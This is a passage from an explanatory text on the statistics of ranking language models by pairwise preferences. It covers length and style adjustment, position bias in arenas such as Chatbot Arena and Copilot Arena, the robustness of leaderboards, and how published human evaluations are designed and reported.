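$z$ measures how much longer A's answer is than B's, and $\lambda$ is the effect of length. In the company's example, $z$ can be 1 when A's answer is longer and −1 when B's is. A win rate of 60.2 percent for the longer answer corresponds to a $\lambda$ of 0.414. A's estimated lead on the log-odds scale is 0.246 without the length term and zero with it.

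*Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena* (Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, August 2024) applied this method to Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two unnamed models and vote. The researchers divided the difference in length between the two answers by their total length. An answer of 520 tokens (words or parts of words) next to one of 500 gets a $z$ of 0.02, while one of 40 tokens next to one of 20 gets 0.33. They added similar terms for headings, bold text and lists, and found that length mattered most.

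The adjustment moved GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini below most of the leading models of the time and raised Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Opus and Llama-3.1-405B substantially. On hard prompts, Claude 3.5 Sonnet tied for first place.

Other leaderboards and later versions of this one have used the same technique. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* (2025) describes a ranking that controls for length, formatting and loading time. Chen, Chiang and colleagues, in *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*, extended Li and colleagues' method to emojis and emotional tone. According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*, in May 2026 the site added terms for two other biases, including a preference for the answer on the left, in a new kind of vote.

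A regression can separate the effect of length from quality only if the length difference varies between pairs. If A's answer were longer in every pair, $z$ would always be 1, and the company would have to estimate both A's lead and the effect of length from a single win rate, which infinitely many combinations of the two would fit. A leaderboard with many models can estimate $\lambda$ from votes on the other models, but this assumes that extra length helps every model equally. That assumption may fail if one model fills the space with examples and another with disclaimers.

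Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, estimate the effect of length separately for each model. Their judge is a version of GPT-4, and the log-odds that it prefers model $m$ to the reference model $b$ on prompt $x$ are

$$(\theta_m-\theta_b)+\phi_m\tanh\!\left(\frac{\Delta L}{\mathrm{sd}(\Delta L)}\right)+(\psi_m-\psi_b)\gamma_x$$

The first part is the difference in strength. In the second, $\Delta L$ is how much longer the model's answer is than the reference answer, and dividing by its standard deviation puts the gap on a common scale. The tanh function levels off, so going from 500 to 600 extra words has less effect than going from 0 to 100. The third part accounts for how hard the prompt is for the reference model. After fitting all three parts, Dubois and colleagues set the length part to zero, calculate the model's chance of winning on each of the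 805 prompts, and average the results.

A weak penalty on $\phi_m$ also guards against cheating. Without it, a developer could cut an answer short whenever the model was doing badly, so that the regression would attribute the losses to length and remove them. With the penalty, the regression attributes poor results to the model first, and attributes to length only what the model doesn't explain.

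The adjustment made scores much harder to raise by writing more. When Dubois and colleagues told a GPT-4 model to be concise or to give as much detail as possible, its win rate ranged from 22.9 to 64.3 percent before adjustment and from 41.9 to 51.6 percent after. *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* reports that another model's adjusted win rate still varied between 23 and 29 percent when only the requested length changed, and describes this as manipulation. Some variation is reasonable, though, because a model may write better answers at one length than at another.

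Adjusting the scores for length also brought them closer to Chatbot Arena's ranking of 38 models. The rank correlation rose from 0.94 to 0.98 (p = 0.07 for the improvement). Because the human votes had not been adjusted for length, the better agreement suggests that GPT-4 favored longer answers more than the voters did, and that the adjustment removed some of the excess. This result isn't evidence that the voters were wrong to prefer longer answers.

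### Padding or useful detail

Hu and colleagues object to adjusting for length afterwards because, they argue, length really does affect what people prefer. They compared the adjusted AlpacaEval score with people's choices for three sets of GPT-4 answers, one of which came from a prompt that asked for detailed, relevant and logical answers.

| GPT-4's instructions | Human win rate, usual references | Human win rate, matched references | Adjusted AlpacaEval score |
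|---|---|---|---|
| Concise | 10.8% | 29.6% | 35.2% |
| Detailed | 61.6% | 56.0% | 54.1% |
| Detailed, relevant and logical | 66.7% | 58.9% | 49.4% |

The adjusted score is meant to estimate what would happen if the lengths were equal, so the second column is a closer test of it than the first. The score differs from the second column by under 6 percentage points on average, and from the first by 16, which Hu and colleagues treat as a failure. It does worst on the third set, where it shows no improvement over GPT-4's usual answers, although people preferred its answers even against references of similar length. One would expect this if the regression had removed real quality along with length.

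Li and colleagues acknowledge the same risk in their own method. When a model explains its reasoning step by step, its answer is both longer and better, and the regression attributes part of the improvement to length. A chapter on training with human feedback in a book from Manning goes further, arguing that style can't be separated from information and that a model that is more fun to use provides something of value.

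The argument for adjusting for length is that developers can raise an unadjusted score without improving the model. According to Dubois and colleagues, the original designers of AlpacaEval did not adjust for length because people showed a similar preference for longer answers, but developers then exploited GPT-4's preference to an extent that probably wouldn't have worked on people. After the adjustment, open models trained on preference ratings fell furthest. The June 2023 version of GPT-4, whose answers were little more than half as long as the reference answers, rose 20 places.

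Hu and colleagues compared TÜLU 2, a family of open models, before and after direct preference optimisation, which trains a model to favour the better-rated answer in each pair. GPT-4 was again the judge. In the largest model, this training lengthened the average answer from 184 to 267 words and raised the win rate by 8.3 points against the usual references and by 7.0 points against references matched for length. In the two smaller models, the gain against matched references was 68 and 79 percent of the gain against the usual ones. On these figures, most of the improvement was not due to length, but a leaderboard without any correction would have exaggerated it.

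Votes alone can't show whether length adds value in the company's study. A's 56.1 percent could come from worked examples that help people fill in a tax form, or from a paragraph at the end of each answer that repeats the beginning. The data would look the same in both cases, and the regression would reduce A's lead to zero in both. The estimates differ in what they tell the company:

| Estimate | What it tells the company |
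|---|---|
| Unadjusted win rate | Which model's answers raters prefer as the models normally write them |
| Win rate with a target length | Which model writes better answers of that length |
| Win rate on pairs of similar length | Which model raters prefer on the prompts where both happen to write about as much |
| Win rate adjusted by regression | Which model raters would prefer if the answers had equal length and nothing else about them changed |

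The unadjusted win rate is the right forecast of what users will choose if they will see the same kind of answers as the raters did and like length as much as the raters do. It is a worse guide if raters reward the appearance of effort while users want a quick reply, or if raters don't check the facts, like the crowd workers who preferred long answers with major errors to short correct ones. Arena responded to the accuracy problem in July 2026 with a leaderboard that scores factual accuracy as well as people's preferences, which measures one part of quality directly rather than inferring it from length.

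To find out why its raters prefer A, the company could have an editor shorten A's answers without removing information, then have raters compare each original with its shortened version in counterbalanced order. If the raters still chose the longer version 60.2 percent of the time, they would be rewarding padding. About 190 independent ratings would give the company an 80 percent chance of detecting a preference of that size.

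## What votes from deployed systems show

The company could also let its users do the rating. On a public arena, people vote on answers to their own questions in return for free access to the models. The best-known example is Chatbot Arena, a website that opened in April 2023 and is now called Arena. As Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) describe in *Chatbot Arena*, a user types any prompt, and two unnamed models answer it side by side. The user picks the better answer, calls a tie or marks both as bad, and can keep chatting before voting. The site then reveals the models' names. By January 2024, about 90,000 people had cast 240,000 votes, an average of 2.7 each.

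Each vote is a block of two models that share a prompt and a voter. Chiang and colleagues chose comparisons over scores because it would have been hard to get so many strangers to use the same grading standard.

Very little is matched across votes. Model A's record comes from different prompts, voters and opponents than model B's. If the site assigns models to voters at random, these differences are random error and average out well over tens of thousands of voters. But random assignment can't balance conditions between models that joined the site at different times. *A Deep Dive into Recent Arena Data*, a report the site published under an earlier name, LMArena, found a substantial increase in hard prompts and coding in votes from after mid-April 2025, so newer models faced more of both. The voters can differ too. In May 2026, Arena updated the score of the image model gpt-image-2 to reflect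 the site's full user base, which implies that the earlier score came from only part of it.

### Joining the votes into a ranking

The Bradley-Terry model links all these small blocks through the opponents that language models share. It gives each language model a single strength score. If that one score described a language model against every opponent, it wouldn't matter which opponents it was compared with.

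How often each pair meets affects the fitted strengths when a single strength per model can't explain the win rates. Suppose A beats B 60 percent of the time, B beats C 60 percent of the time, and C beats A 60 percent of the time. If every pair meets equally often, the three models get equal strengths. If eight in ten votes are between A and B, A gets a higher strength than B and an expected 58 percent of the votes against it.

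The risk was real on Chatbot Arena because the site chose the pairs for which another vote would most reduce uncertainty. Chiang and colleagues divided each vote's weight by the probability of choosing that pair, so that every pair counts equally. Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, which sets out the current rules, gives public models roughly equal chances of selection and still reweights the votes. It states that the scores will be unbiased however the site sets those chances. The weights correct for the mix of opponents but can't correct for a change in the prompts or the voters.

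The site lists a model once its score has stabilised, which takes at least 1,000 votes. With 1,000 decisive votes against equally strong opponents, the 95 percent confidence interval extends about 22 Elo points either side of the score.

### Copilot Arena

Chi and colleagues collected votes inside the code editor. Their extension showed two completions, one above the other. Programmers voted by accepting one, pressing Tab for the top completion or Shift-Tab for the bottom, and kept typing if they wanted neither. The extension waited for both models to finish before showing anything, so the faster model didn't appear first. In three months it served more than 4.5 million suggestions from ten models and collected 11,604 votes from 1,642 users, or roughly one vote for every 390 suggestions.

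Users chose the top completion 86 percent of the time. Chi and colleagues suspected that users were doing this by reflex, since Tab is the easier keystroke, so they checked how long users took to vote. The median was 6 seconds for the top completion and 9 seconds for the bottom one. The researchers concluded that choosing the top completion was not automatic.

Six seconds is probably too long for a pure reflex, but it gives people time to read the top completion, find it good enough and accept it without looking at the other. A further analysis suggests that this happens. People who chose the bottom completion took longer when the two completions were more alike, as one would expect if they were comparing them, but people who chose the top one did not.

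Random order kept the position effect from biasing the ranking, because each model had the same chance of the better position. But the effect still made the ranking less precise, and the analysis did nothing to reduce that loss. The regression coded the top model as 1 and the bottom model as −1 and predicted whether the top one won. It had no intercept, which in this coding would have been the order term described earlier. In a second version of the ranking, Chi and colleagues adjusted for response length and waiting time, but not for position. By the earlier calculation, adding the order term would have improved precision about as much as doubling the number of votes.

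The published strengths run from 0.07 for DeepSeek Coder to −0.15 for GPT-4o mini. By the paper's formula, the best model would win 55 percent of its comparisons with the worst. The confidence intervals are too narrow for 11,604 votes on that scale, but they fit if the strengths are base-10 logarithms, which would raise the figure to 62 percent. On either scale, position effects make the gap look smaller. With an order term large enough to split votes between equal completions 86–14, the same votes would imply that, without position effects, the best model wins 61 percent of these comparisons by the paper's formula, or 73 percent with base-10 logarithms.

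Chance differences in how often each model appeared on top may also have affected the middle of the table. Each model took part in about 2,300 comparisons on average. With that many comparisons, the share in which a model appears on top will typically differ from half by about one percentage point, which changes its win rate by about 0.7 points. The five models in the middle differ by only one or two points in expected win rate.

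The results also depended on what people were programming. Chi and colleagues counted how often one model's win rate against another changed by more than 16.6 points between two kinds of task. This happened in 28 of 90 cases when they compared website or server code with algorithm problems, but in six when they compared Python with other programming languages. Some of these changes must be due to chance, because each pair of models had an average of about 260 votes, divided between two groups. Still, the difference between the two comparisons suggests a sizeable model-by-prompt interaction, which matching the prompt within each vote doesn't remove.

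### Keeping only the votes for the second completion

Mittal, Shar and colleagues (2026), in *Comparing Developer and LLM Biases in Code Evaluation*, used votes from Copilot Arena to test whether language models can predict programmers' choices. They kept only votes for the second completion, because people who accepted the first may never have looked at the alternative. If people chose the first completion at the platform's overall rate, this discarded 86 percent of the votes.

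Whether the remaining votes measure quality fairly depends on why people chose the first completion. Suppose model A would win 62.2 percent of votes against another model if position had no effect. If people cast 72 percent of votes for the first completion without reading, and the other votes depend only on quality, the filter removes every careless vote and A wins the correct 62.2 percent of those that remain.

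If everyone reads both completions but leans towards the first, the filter exaggerates the difference. A completion then needs a larger advantage in quality to win from second place, so the filter selects unusually one-sided pairs. With an order term of 1.815, A wins 21.2 percent of its comparisons in second place and B wins 9.0 percent, so A's share of the surviving votes is 70.2 percent. The response times suggest that many programmers didn't compare the completions, which supports using the filter, but they aren't enough to determine how many.

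The filter also made the second completion the correct answer in every example, so a model that always chose it would have scored 100 percent on the pairs in their original order. Mittal and colleagues avoided this problem by showing each pair in both orders and checking whether the choice stayed the same. The best automated judge got 60.8 percent right.

A small check with human annotators is consistent with the idea that the filter removed careless votes. The majority of annotators agreed with the original user on 25 of 30 code completions, compared with 20 of 30 edits and 21 of 30 chat answers, which had not been filtered this way. But differences of four or five examples in 30 could easily be due to chance, and the tasks were different.

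### Several votes in one conversation

On Arena, a user can continue a conversation after voting. The site draws two new models, and the user asks them a follow-up question. To keep the comparison fair, the site gives both models the previous round's winning answer as part of the conversation. LMArena released 140,000 conversations in July 2025 and numbered the votes within each one. About 70 percent of the votes were first votes, so the average conversation had 1.4 votes, but the longest had 118.

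Votes in the same conversation usually come from one person on one topic, so they are not independent. Drawing new models for each vote reduces this problem. If the site draws evenly from 50 models, two successive pairs share a model only 8 percent of the time, so a voter's liking for one model rarely counts twice in a row. But a preference for long or confident answers benefits many models, and someone who votes 118 times applies it each time. LMArena used only first votes for its statistics on topics and languages, so that long conversations wouldn't dominate, but it counted every vote in the leaderboard. The standard errors that Chiang and colleagues used allow for errors in the statistical model's formula but not for dependence between votes. The released data identify each conversation, so an analyst could cluster the standard errors by conversation.

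Passing on the winning answer also creates carryover. Both new models receive the same text, so it doesn't directly favour either, but one may be better at continuing in that style. After a tie or a verdict that both answers are bad, each new model instead receives the previous answer from its own side of the screen. This is a more obvious problem, because the models then respond to the same question with different histories and the vote no longer compares them on the same prompt.

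Scores changed with the number of earlier votes. LMArena compared scores from first votes alone with scores from all votes. Every Gemini model, o4-mini and GPT-4.1 scored lower when later votes were included, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Llama 4 Maverick scored higher. Part of this may come from the prompts, since people who ask follow-up questions probably have different tasks from people who stop after one.

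LMArena then looked at conversations in which the previous winner was also a Gemini model. In these conversations, Gemini 2.5 Pro's results fell much less from the first vote to the second, and Gemini 2.5 Flash's fell even less. LMArena takes this as a sign that Gemini models do better when the conversation so far comes from their own family. The same test on OpenAI's models gave mixed results. But a Gemini model had just won with the same voter on the same topic, so the voter may have liked Gemini's style, or the topic may have suited Gemini models. The site could separate these explanations by choosing at random which of the two earlier answers to pass on.

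The analysis does not compare left and right. The comparison would be easy to make, because the released data show which side won each vote.

### Interrupting an ordinary chat

Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025) describes an arena in which the user chooses one of the two models, rather than having it drawn at random. While users chat with their chosen model, the application occasionally offers a comparison with a challenger, which they can decline before seeing any answers. If they accept, both models answer anonymously. The winning answer stays in the conversation, and the application suggests switching to the winning model. If there is a tie, the current model's answer stays.

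This design matches the prompt and the voter within each comparison, but the current model may have an advantage because the user chose it and because it may have written the conversation so far. Suppose being the current model adds 0.2 to the log-odds of winning, and model A is the current model in 80 percent of its comparisons with model B. A then wins about 53 percent of the votes even if the models are equally good.

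Scale AI adds a term for the current model and a fixed intercept to the Bradley-Terry regression, but reports no estimate for either. A single term fully corrects for the advantage of being the current model only if that advantage is the same for every model. If people who choose model A are especially attached to its style while model B's users are indifferent, some of A's advantage remains after the correction.

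The report does contain limited evidence about whether position affected votes. The left-hand answer won 67 percent of the time when it was 2,000 tokens longer than the other, and 20 percent when it was 2,000 tokens shorter. Without a position effect, the right-hand answer would also win 20 percent of the time when it was the shorter one, leaving 13 percent for ties in both cases. A higher share of ties would mean that voters favoured the left, and a lower share that they favoured the right, but the text doesn't give that share.

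Repeated voting is less of a concern on this platform because Scale AI allows each verified person only one account. About 60 percent of participants made three comparisons or fewer, and people with fewer than 20 accounted for 95.3 percent of the total.

Arena began a similar experiment in March 2026, turning 10 percent of ordinary chats into comparisons between two randomly drawn models. On 12 May it started counting these votes in its leaderboards. Arena reported that voters favoured the model on the left and models from the same company as the one that had written the earlier part of the conversation. It added a term for each bias to the Bradley-Terry regression for its text, vision, search and document rankings.

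Arena doesn't report the size of either bias, and it corrects for position only in the new votes. A stronger left-hand preference in these chats could arise because users hadn't asked for a comparison and may have wanted to get on with their conversation. The site also discards skipped votes, so every vote it counts has a winner, and some users who saw no difference may have clicked on the left. As with Gemini, the advantage for the same company could come from the text of the conversation or from the user, who had chosen to talk to that company's model.

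The rest of the design has changed little. According to Arena's *FAQ*, only votes cast while the models are anonymous count, the site draws new models after every vote, and people can vote as often as they like. In June 2026 the site opened a leaderboard for AI agents, which uses both preferences and signs of success and failure in people's actual sessions, such as retries and file downloads.

### Even and uneven schedules

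In *Ranking Unraveled*, Daynauth, Clarke and colleagues (2025) compared ranking methods on two datasets. The first came from Chatbot Arena and had 244,978 comparisons among 57 models, with 954 to 30,416 per model. The second came from a controlled evaluation in which every reviewer judged the same number of models. It had 2,858 comparisons among 11 models, with 501 to 529 per model.

They tested whether each method kept the order of three models when the votes were consistent, meaning that most voters preferred A to B, B to C and A to C. They also fitted each method to three quarters of the data, predicted the winners in the rest, and measured the accuracy of those predictions with the F1 score, which ranges from 0 to 1. Elo updates the models' ratings after each comparison. Glicko does too, and also tracks how uncertain each rating is. The Markov chain method uses a random walk that tends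 to move towards winners, and ranks models by how often the walk visits them.

| Method | Orders kept, arena | Orders kept, controlled | F1, arena | F1, controlled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry | 77% | 57% | 0.82 | 0.87 |
| Elo | 68% | 53% | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Glicko | 57% | 53% | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| Markov chain | 51% | 52% | 0.77 | 0.88 |

With an even schedule, the choice of method made almost no difference to the predictions. Even a ranking by plain win rate correlated at 0.98 with the Bradley-Terry ranking, compared with 0.91 on the arena data. When all the models face the same opponents about equally often, win rates need little statistical adjustment.

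But most of the methods kept fewer three-way orders in the controlled data, probably because each pair of models had only about 52 comparisons. When two models are close, a majority of 52 votes often favours the weaker one.

Daynauth and colleagues blame the uneven schedule for Bradley-Terry's weaker predictions on the arena data. Michigan Engineering's *AI leaderboards can be trustworthy by following these tips* (2025), their university's summary of the work, goes further, warning that the method could make a new model look stronger than it is. The comparison can't establish this, because the two datasets also differ in their models, questions, voters and size. Uneven numbers of comparisons alone do not bias the estimated strengths towards new models, but strengths estimated from fewer comparisons are less precise. A model with 954 comparisons has a standard error more than five times that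 of a model with 30,416, so a ranking that ignores the uncertainty will place some new models too high and others too low.

### How few votes can change the leader

In *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*, Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025) looked for the smallest set of votes whose removal would change a ranking. Because trying every possible set would take far too long, they used a formula to estimate how much each vote affects the gap in strength between two models, removed the most influential votes and fitted the strengths again.

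In a set of 39,716 Chatbot Arena votes without ties, removing nine votes replaced one version of GPT-4 with another at the top of the ranking. Removing five of Qwen1.5-72B-chat's wins over the second-placed model took it out of the top five. In the version of the paper published in 2026, removing only 0.003 percent of the votes changed the leader.

These are worst cases. Nine votes removed at random would almost never have such an effect, and the result mostly means that the top two models were practically tied. Suppose only two models are competing and A has won a share $p$ of the votes. Removing a fraction

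$$2p-1$$

of all the votes, taken entirely from A's wins, brings the two level. For A's lead to be statistically significant, this fraction has to be more than about $1.96/\sqrt{n}$, where $n$ is the number of votes. With a million votes, a significant lead can therefore disappear after the removal of 0.2 percent of them. A nine-vote lead, on the other hand, is less than one standard error if more than 81 votes decided it.

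The same calculation makes it harder to interpret a comparison with MT-Bench, where experts judged answers to a fixed set of questions. Huang and colleagues had to remove 83 of its 2,575 votes, or 3.2 percent, to change the leader. They suggest that the expert judges and carefully written questions made the ranking more robust. But the top model on MT-Bench won 63 percent of its direct comparisons with the runner-up, compared with 55 percent on Chatbot Arena, and a larger lead takes more votes to overturn however good the judges are. At the same level of statistical significance, overturning a lead also requires removing a larger fraction of the votes in a smaller dataset.

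Chiang and colleagues handled near-ties by ranking one model below another only if their confidence intervals didn't overlap. In an example published with *Arena-Rank*, LMArena's open-source ranking code, OpenAI's o3 scored 1079.4 and its chatgpt-4o-latest scored 1078.1, each with an interval of about 6.5 points either side. That gap corresponds to o3 winning 50.2 percent of the votes between them.

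## How published studies design their human evaluations

To judge a published comparison of language models, a reader needs to know how many people rated the outputs, which outputs each person saw and in what order, and how the analysis treated repeated ratings from the same person. Three surveys have checked how often researchers report these details. *Best practices for the human evaluation of automatically generated text* (van der Lee, Gatt and colleagues, 2019) covers 89 papers from two 2018 conferences, about 50 of which included a human evaluation, and records what they stated about raters, design and analysis. *How to Evaluate a Summarizer* (Steen and Markert, 2021) covers 95 human evaluations in 58 papers on automatic summarisation. *Illusions of the Gold Standard* (Mei, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) covers 284 papers in which people judged longer generated texts, such as dialogues and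 stories. A dash in the table means that the survey does not give that figure.

| What the paper or study reports | van der Lee and colleagues, 2018 papers | Steen and Markert, 2017–2019 studies | Mei and colleagues, 2024–2025 papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of raters | 55% | 39% | 77% |
| Full assignment of raters to outputs | – | 27% | – |
| Order, randomisation or similar details | 12.5% | – | – |
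| Statistical analysis | 33% | 51% | 9% |

The last row mixes different measures. Mei and colleagues counted only papers that gave a standard error, a standard deviation or a confidence interval, so a paper with only a p-value would not count. Otherwise, they accepted any mention of a detail. Even so, more than half of the papers gave seven or fewer of the 20 details on their list, and none had used a power calculation to choose the sample size. More papers now seem to state the number of raters, although the surveys cover different kinds of research. Mei and colleagues cite earlier reviews by Howcroft, Belz, Thomson and others when they warn that differences in method between studies make results hard to replicate.

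Few papers describe the order of presentation. The 12.5 percent includes papers that reported any of several details, including random order, counterbalancing and whether raters judged different qualities at the same time. It is unclear whether practice has improved since 2018, because Mei and colleagues asked 37 questions about each paper but none about order or which raters judged which models. Only 22 percent of the papers they reviewed used pairwise comparisons, but carryover and fatigue can also affect scores for single outputs.

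If a study doesn't report how it assigned raters, readers may not be able to tell how many people took part. As Steen and Markert point out, 100 summaries with three ratings each could involve three people or 300. Only six of the 49 crowdsourced studies in their survey described the full design. *Human Evaluation of Creative NLG Systems* (2021), a survey of research on poems, jokes and similar texts, found that papers usually didn't discuss how many outputs each person judged, though one reported a limit of 30.

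### Crossed designs with three or four raters

Most papers that describe how they assigned outputs to raters used a crossed design, in which every rater judges every output. This was true of 83 percent of the 2018 papers that gave the necessary figures, and of almost all of the 26 summarisation studies with a full description. The true share is probably lower, because a study in which three raters judge everything is easier to describe than one with a changing group of crowdworkers.

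The median number of raters was four in the 2018 papers and three in the papers from 2024 and 2025. With so few raters, their preferences for particular models remain a large source of error. Using the invented variances from the company's example, the standard error can't fall below 0.18 points with three crossed raters, or below 0.10 with ten.

The usual tests do not account for this uncertainty. Of the 95 summarisation studies, 34 used t-tests or analysis of variance, which treat ratings (or pairs of ratings) as independent, and Steen and Markert knew of no summarisation study that had used a mixed model. To measure the effect, they collected ratings from 60 people for each task, estimated how much the raters' leniency and preferences varied, and simulated studies of equally good systems, each with 100 documents and three ratings per summary. When the same three raters gave all the ratings,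 tests at the 5 percent level found a false difference about 40 percent of the time, compared with about 8 percent when there were 60 raters.

### Four designs from 2026

In *Response drift across frontier large language models*, 47 people scored ten models' answers to 62 questions against experts' reference answers. *An Enigma of Artificial Reason* (Sun, Yeo and colleagues, 2026) compared how well 195 people solved maths problems with how well they graded other solutions, some of which reached the right answer by faulty reasoning. *ComplLLM* had 232 people judge whether conversations were toxic and compared four conditions, three of which included extra help. *The Effects of Incremental Instruction Delivery on Language-Model Creative Writing* compared stories that models wrote from a complete brief with stories they wrote as the brief arrived in stages. In one part of that study, a single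 reviewer judged each of 30 pairs of stories.

| Study | Blocked | Balanced | Left open |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Response drift across frontier large language models* | Rater and question | Order of presentation | Raters' preferences for particular models |
| Sun and colleagues | Person | Problem sets across tasks, and whether solving or grading came first | People's reactions to particular problems |
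| *ComplLLM* | Person | Order of the four conditions, approximately | Lasting effects of the help, and results beyond 28 conversations |
| *The Effects of Incremental Instruction Delivery on Language-Model Creative Writing*, 30-pair part | Brief, model and reviewer | Models and genres | Disagreement between reviewers, and exact balance of left and right |

### The cost of crossing everything

Each participant in *Response drift across frontier large language models* gave 620 ratings, because the design crossed raters with questions as well as with models. The study allowed no more than 60 ratings per session to limit fatigue, which can make raters less accurate even when the order is balanced. Each volunteer therefore needed at least 11 sessions, and the median participant took 30 days.

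Differences in leniency would also have cancelled out if each participant had scored all ten models on only six questions. The work would have taken about six hours instead of 60, and each question would still have had four or five raters. That would have been ample to detect the 28-point gap between the second and third models, but not the small gaps between lower-ranked models. It would also have given less detail about individual questions, which the study was meant to examine. Steen and Markert used a similar design to collect their own scores. Each rater scored five summaries of each of five documents, 25 in all, and three raters scored each set of documents.

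The analysis made little use of the shared questions. The study concluded that eight of the ten models were statistically indistinguishable, using tests that treated each model's 62 question averages as an independent sample. But those averages correlated at 0.85 to 0.95 between the eight models. On a scale where 0 is a perfect match to the reference answers and 100 is no match, Llama averaged 77.6 and ChatGPT 80.4. Judging from the published confidence intervals, that gap is 1.2 standard errors in an unpaired analysis and at least 3 in a paired one. Pairing might therefore have distinguished some of the eight models, even after correcting for multiple comparisons.

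Neither the paired calculation nor the study's mixed model accounts for raters' preferences for particular models. The mixed model has intercepts for raters and questions but no model-by-rater interaction. Each rater gave every model 62 ratings, so the study had unusually good data for estimating that interaction.

### Seeing the same material again

Crossing also exposes raters to the same material repeatedly. In the response-drift study, each person read ten answers to every question. Participants had collected the answers themselves, so even with the models' names hidden, they could have remembered an answer or recognised a model's style. Each person scored a separate set of answers, so differences between two people's scores for a model could come from the raters or the answers.

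Sun and colleagues never showed a participant the same problem twice, because someone who has just solved a problem can easily grade another solution to it, which would have spoiled the comparison. They divided 60 problems into four sets of 15 and used a Latin square to rotate the sets among four tasks: solving problems, grading correct solutions, grading wrong ones, and grading faulty reasoning with a right answer. Each person did three items per task, and each task drew on a different set. Across the group, every set appeared in every task. Half the participants solved problems first and the other half graded first. The median session took 38 minutes.

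The company could use the same method by showing half of the raters A's answers to the first half of the prompts and B's answers to the second half, and showing the other raters the reverse. Every rater would judge both models, and every prompt would have answers from both, but no rater would see two answers to the same prompt. A rater's reaction to a particular prompt would no longer cancel out of the comparison between the models, but this matters little in the company's example.

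The analysis also has to account for this design. People solved 80.8 percent of the problems correctly, but correctly judged only 74.5 percent of the solutions with faulty reasoning and a right answer. Sun and colleagues reported this difference as significant, but their test treated the 585 responses in each task as independent. Having the same people do both tasks should make the comparison more precise than the test assumes. But one person's three responses may resemble each other, as may the roughly ten responses to each item, which would make the comparison less precise. The reported p-value could therefore be too high or too low.

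*ComplLLM* also divided its 28 conversations into four sets of seven and randomly assigned the sets to the four conditions. Participants were right 60.9 percent of the time with the new system's hints and 49.8 percent without help. The study analysed the decisions with a preregistered hierarchical model. Its 95 percent interval for the hints extends 4.2 points either side of the estimate, compared with about 2.4 if all 1,624 decisions in that condition had been independent. An analysis that allows for related decisions would be expected to produce a wider interval.

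Keeping the conversations separate doesn't stop people from learning. A participant who has seen hints about seven conversations may know what to look for in the next seven, even without help. That would raise the score in the condition without help, so the study may understate the benefit of the hints even though the order varied. The study also used few conversations. Each one received about 58 decisions in each condition, but recruiting more people would not show whether the hints work as well on other conversations.

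### One reviewer per pair

Having one reviewer judge each pair keeps the workload small and, as the translation archive showed, leaves more of the budget for new material. However, readers can't tell whether another reviewer would have made the same choice. *The Effects of Incremental Instruction Delivery on Language-Model Creative Writing* used its 30 pairs to test a language model as a judge. The model agreed with the human reviewer about which story followed the brief better on 63 percent of the pairs, but about overall quality on only 40 percent. The lower figure could mean that the model judges overall quality badly or that people disagree about it.

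Another part of the study suggests that human disagreement plays a large role. Three reviewers scored both stories in 50 pairs, and Krippendorff's alpha ranged from 0.04 for originality, barely above chance, to 0.23 for craft. If people would often have disagreed about the 30 pairs too, even an excellent automated judge couldn't have consistently matched the one reviewer who judged each pair. A second person could have judged some of those pairs to give a rough measure of disagreement. Even among papers with more than one rater in the survey by Mei and colleagues, only 51 percent reported a measure of agreement.

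Although the three reviewers disagreed, their average scores for structure were 0.53 points higher on the five-point scale for stories from a complete brief, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.31 to 0.74. The study calculated this interval by resampling the pairs of stories while keeping the same three reviewers, so the interval shows how much the result might change with other stories but not with other reviewers. Simulations by Steen and Markert suggest that the uncertainty from the choice of reviewers can be large.

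The same scores illustrate blocking. As a check, the study subtracted each reviewer's average score before combining the ratings. The difference in structure scores stayed at 0.527 because each reviewer had scored every story, so differences in leniency had already cancelled out. For characterisation, where reviewers had marked eight ratings as not applicable, the adjustment changed the difference from 0.193 to 0.208.

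The 30-pair part used random order without counterbalancing, so stories from the complete brief had about a one-in-ten chance of appearing on the same side in at least 20 pairs. Showing them on each side in exactly 15 pairs would have required no extra ratings.

### Software for running these designs

*Human evaluation of automatically generated text* (2021) gives guidance on each stage of an evaluation, from planning to release. Software can now handle much of the design. *PANEL* (Spanio, Poltronieri and Rocamora, 2026) presents a free web platform that a laboratory can run on its own server to collect judgments of text, images, audio or video. For outputs shown one at a time, the researcher chooses balanced random, blocked or counterbalanced assignment, and the platform decides what each person sees and in what order. It can also show two outputs for the same prompt side by side and calculate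 win rates and Bradley-Terry strengths.

PANEL's standard tests account for repeated ratings by one person, and its power calculator can use pilot data to estimate how many participants a study needs. Spanio and colleagues do not mention an order term for the Bradley-Terry strengths, so a researcher who expects a strong position effect may have to fit one separately. PANEL exports the ratings and a log of events. If researchers published these files with their results, others could probably reconstruct who judged what, which was impossible for nearly three quarters of the summarisation studies.
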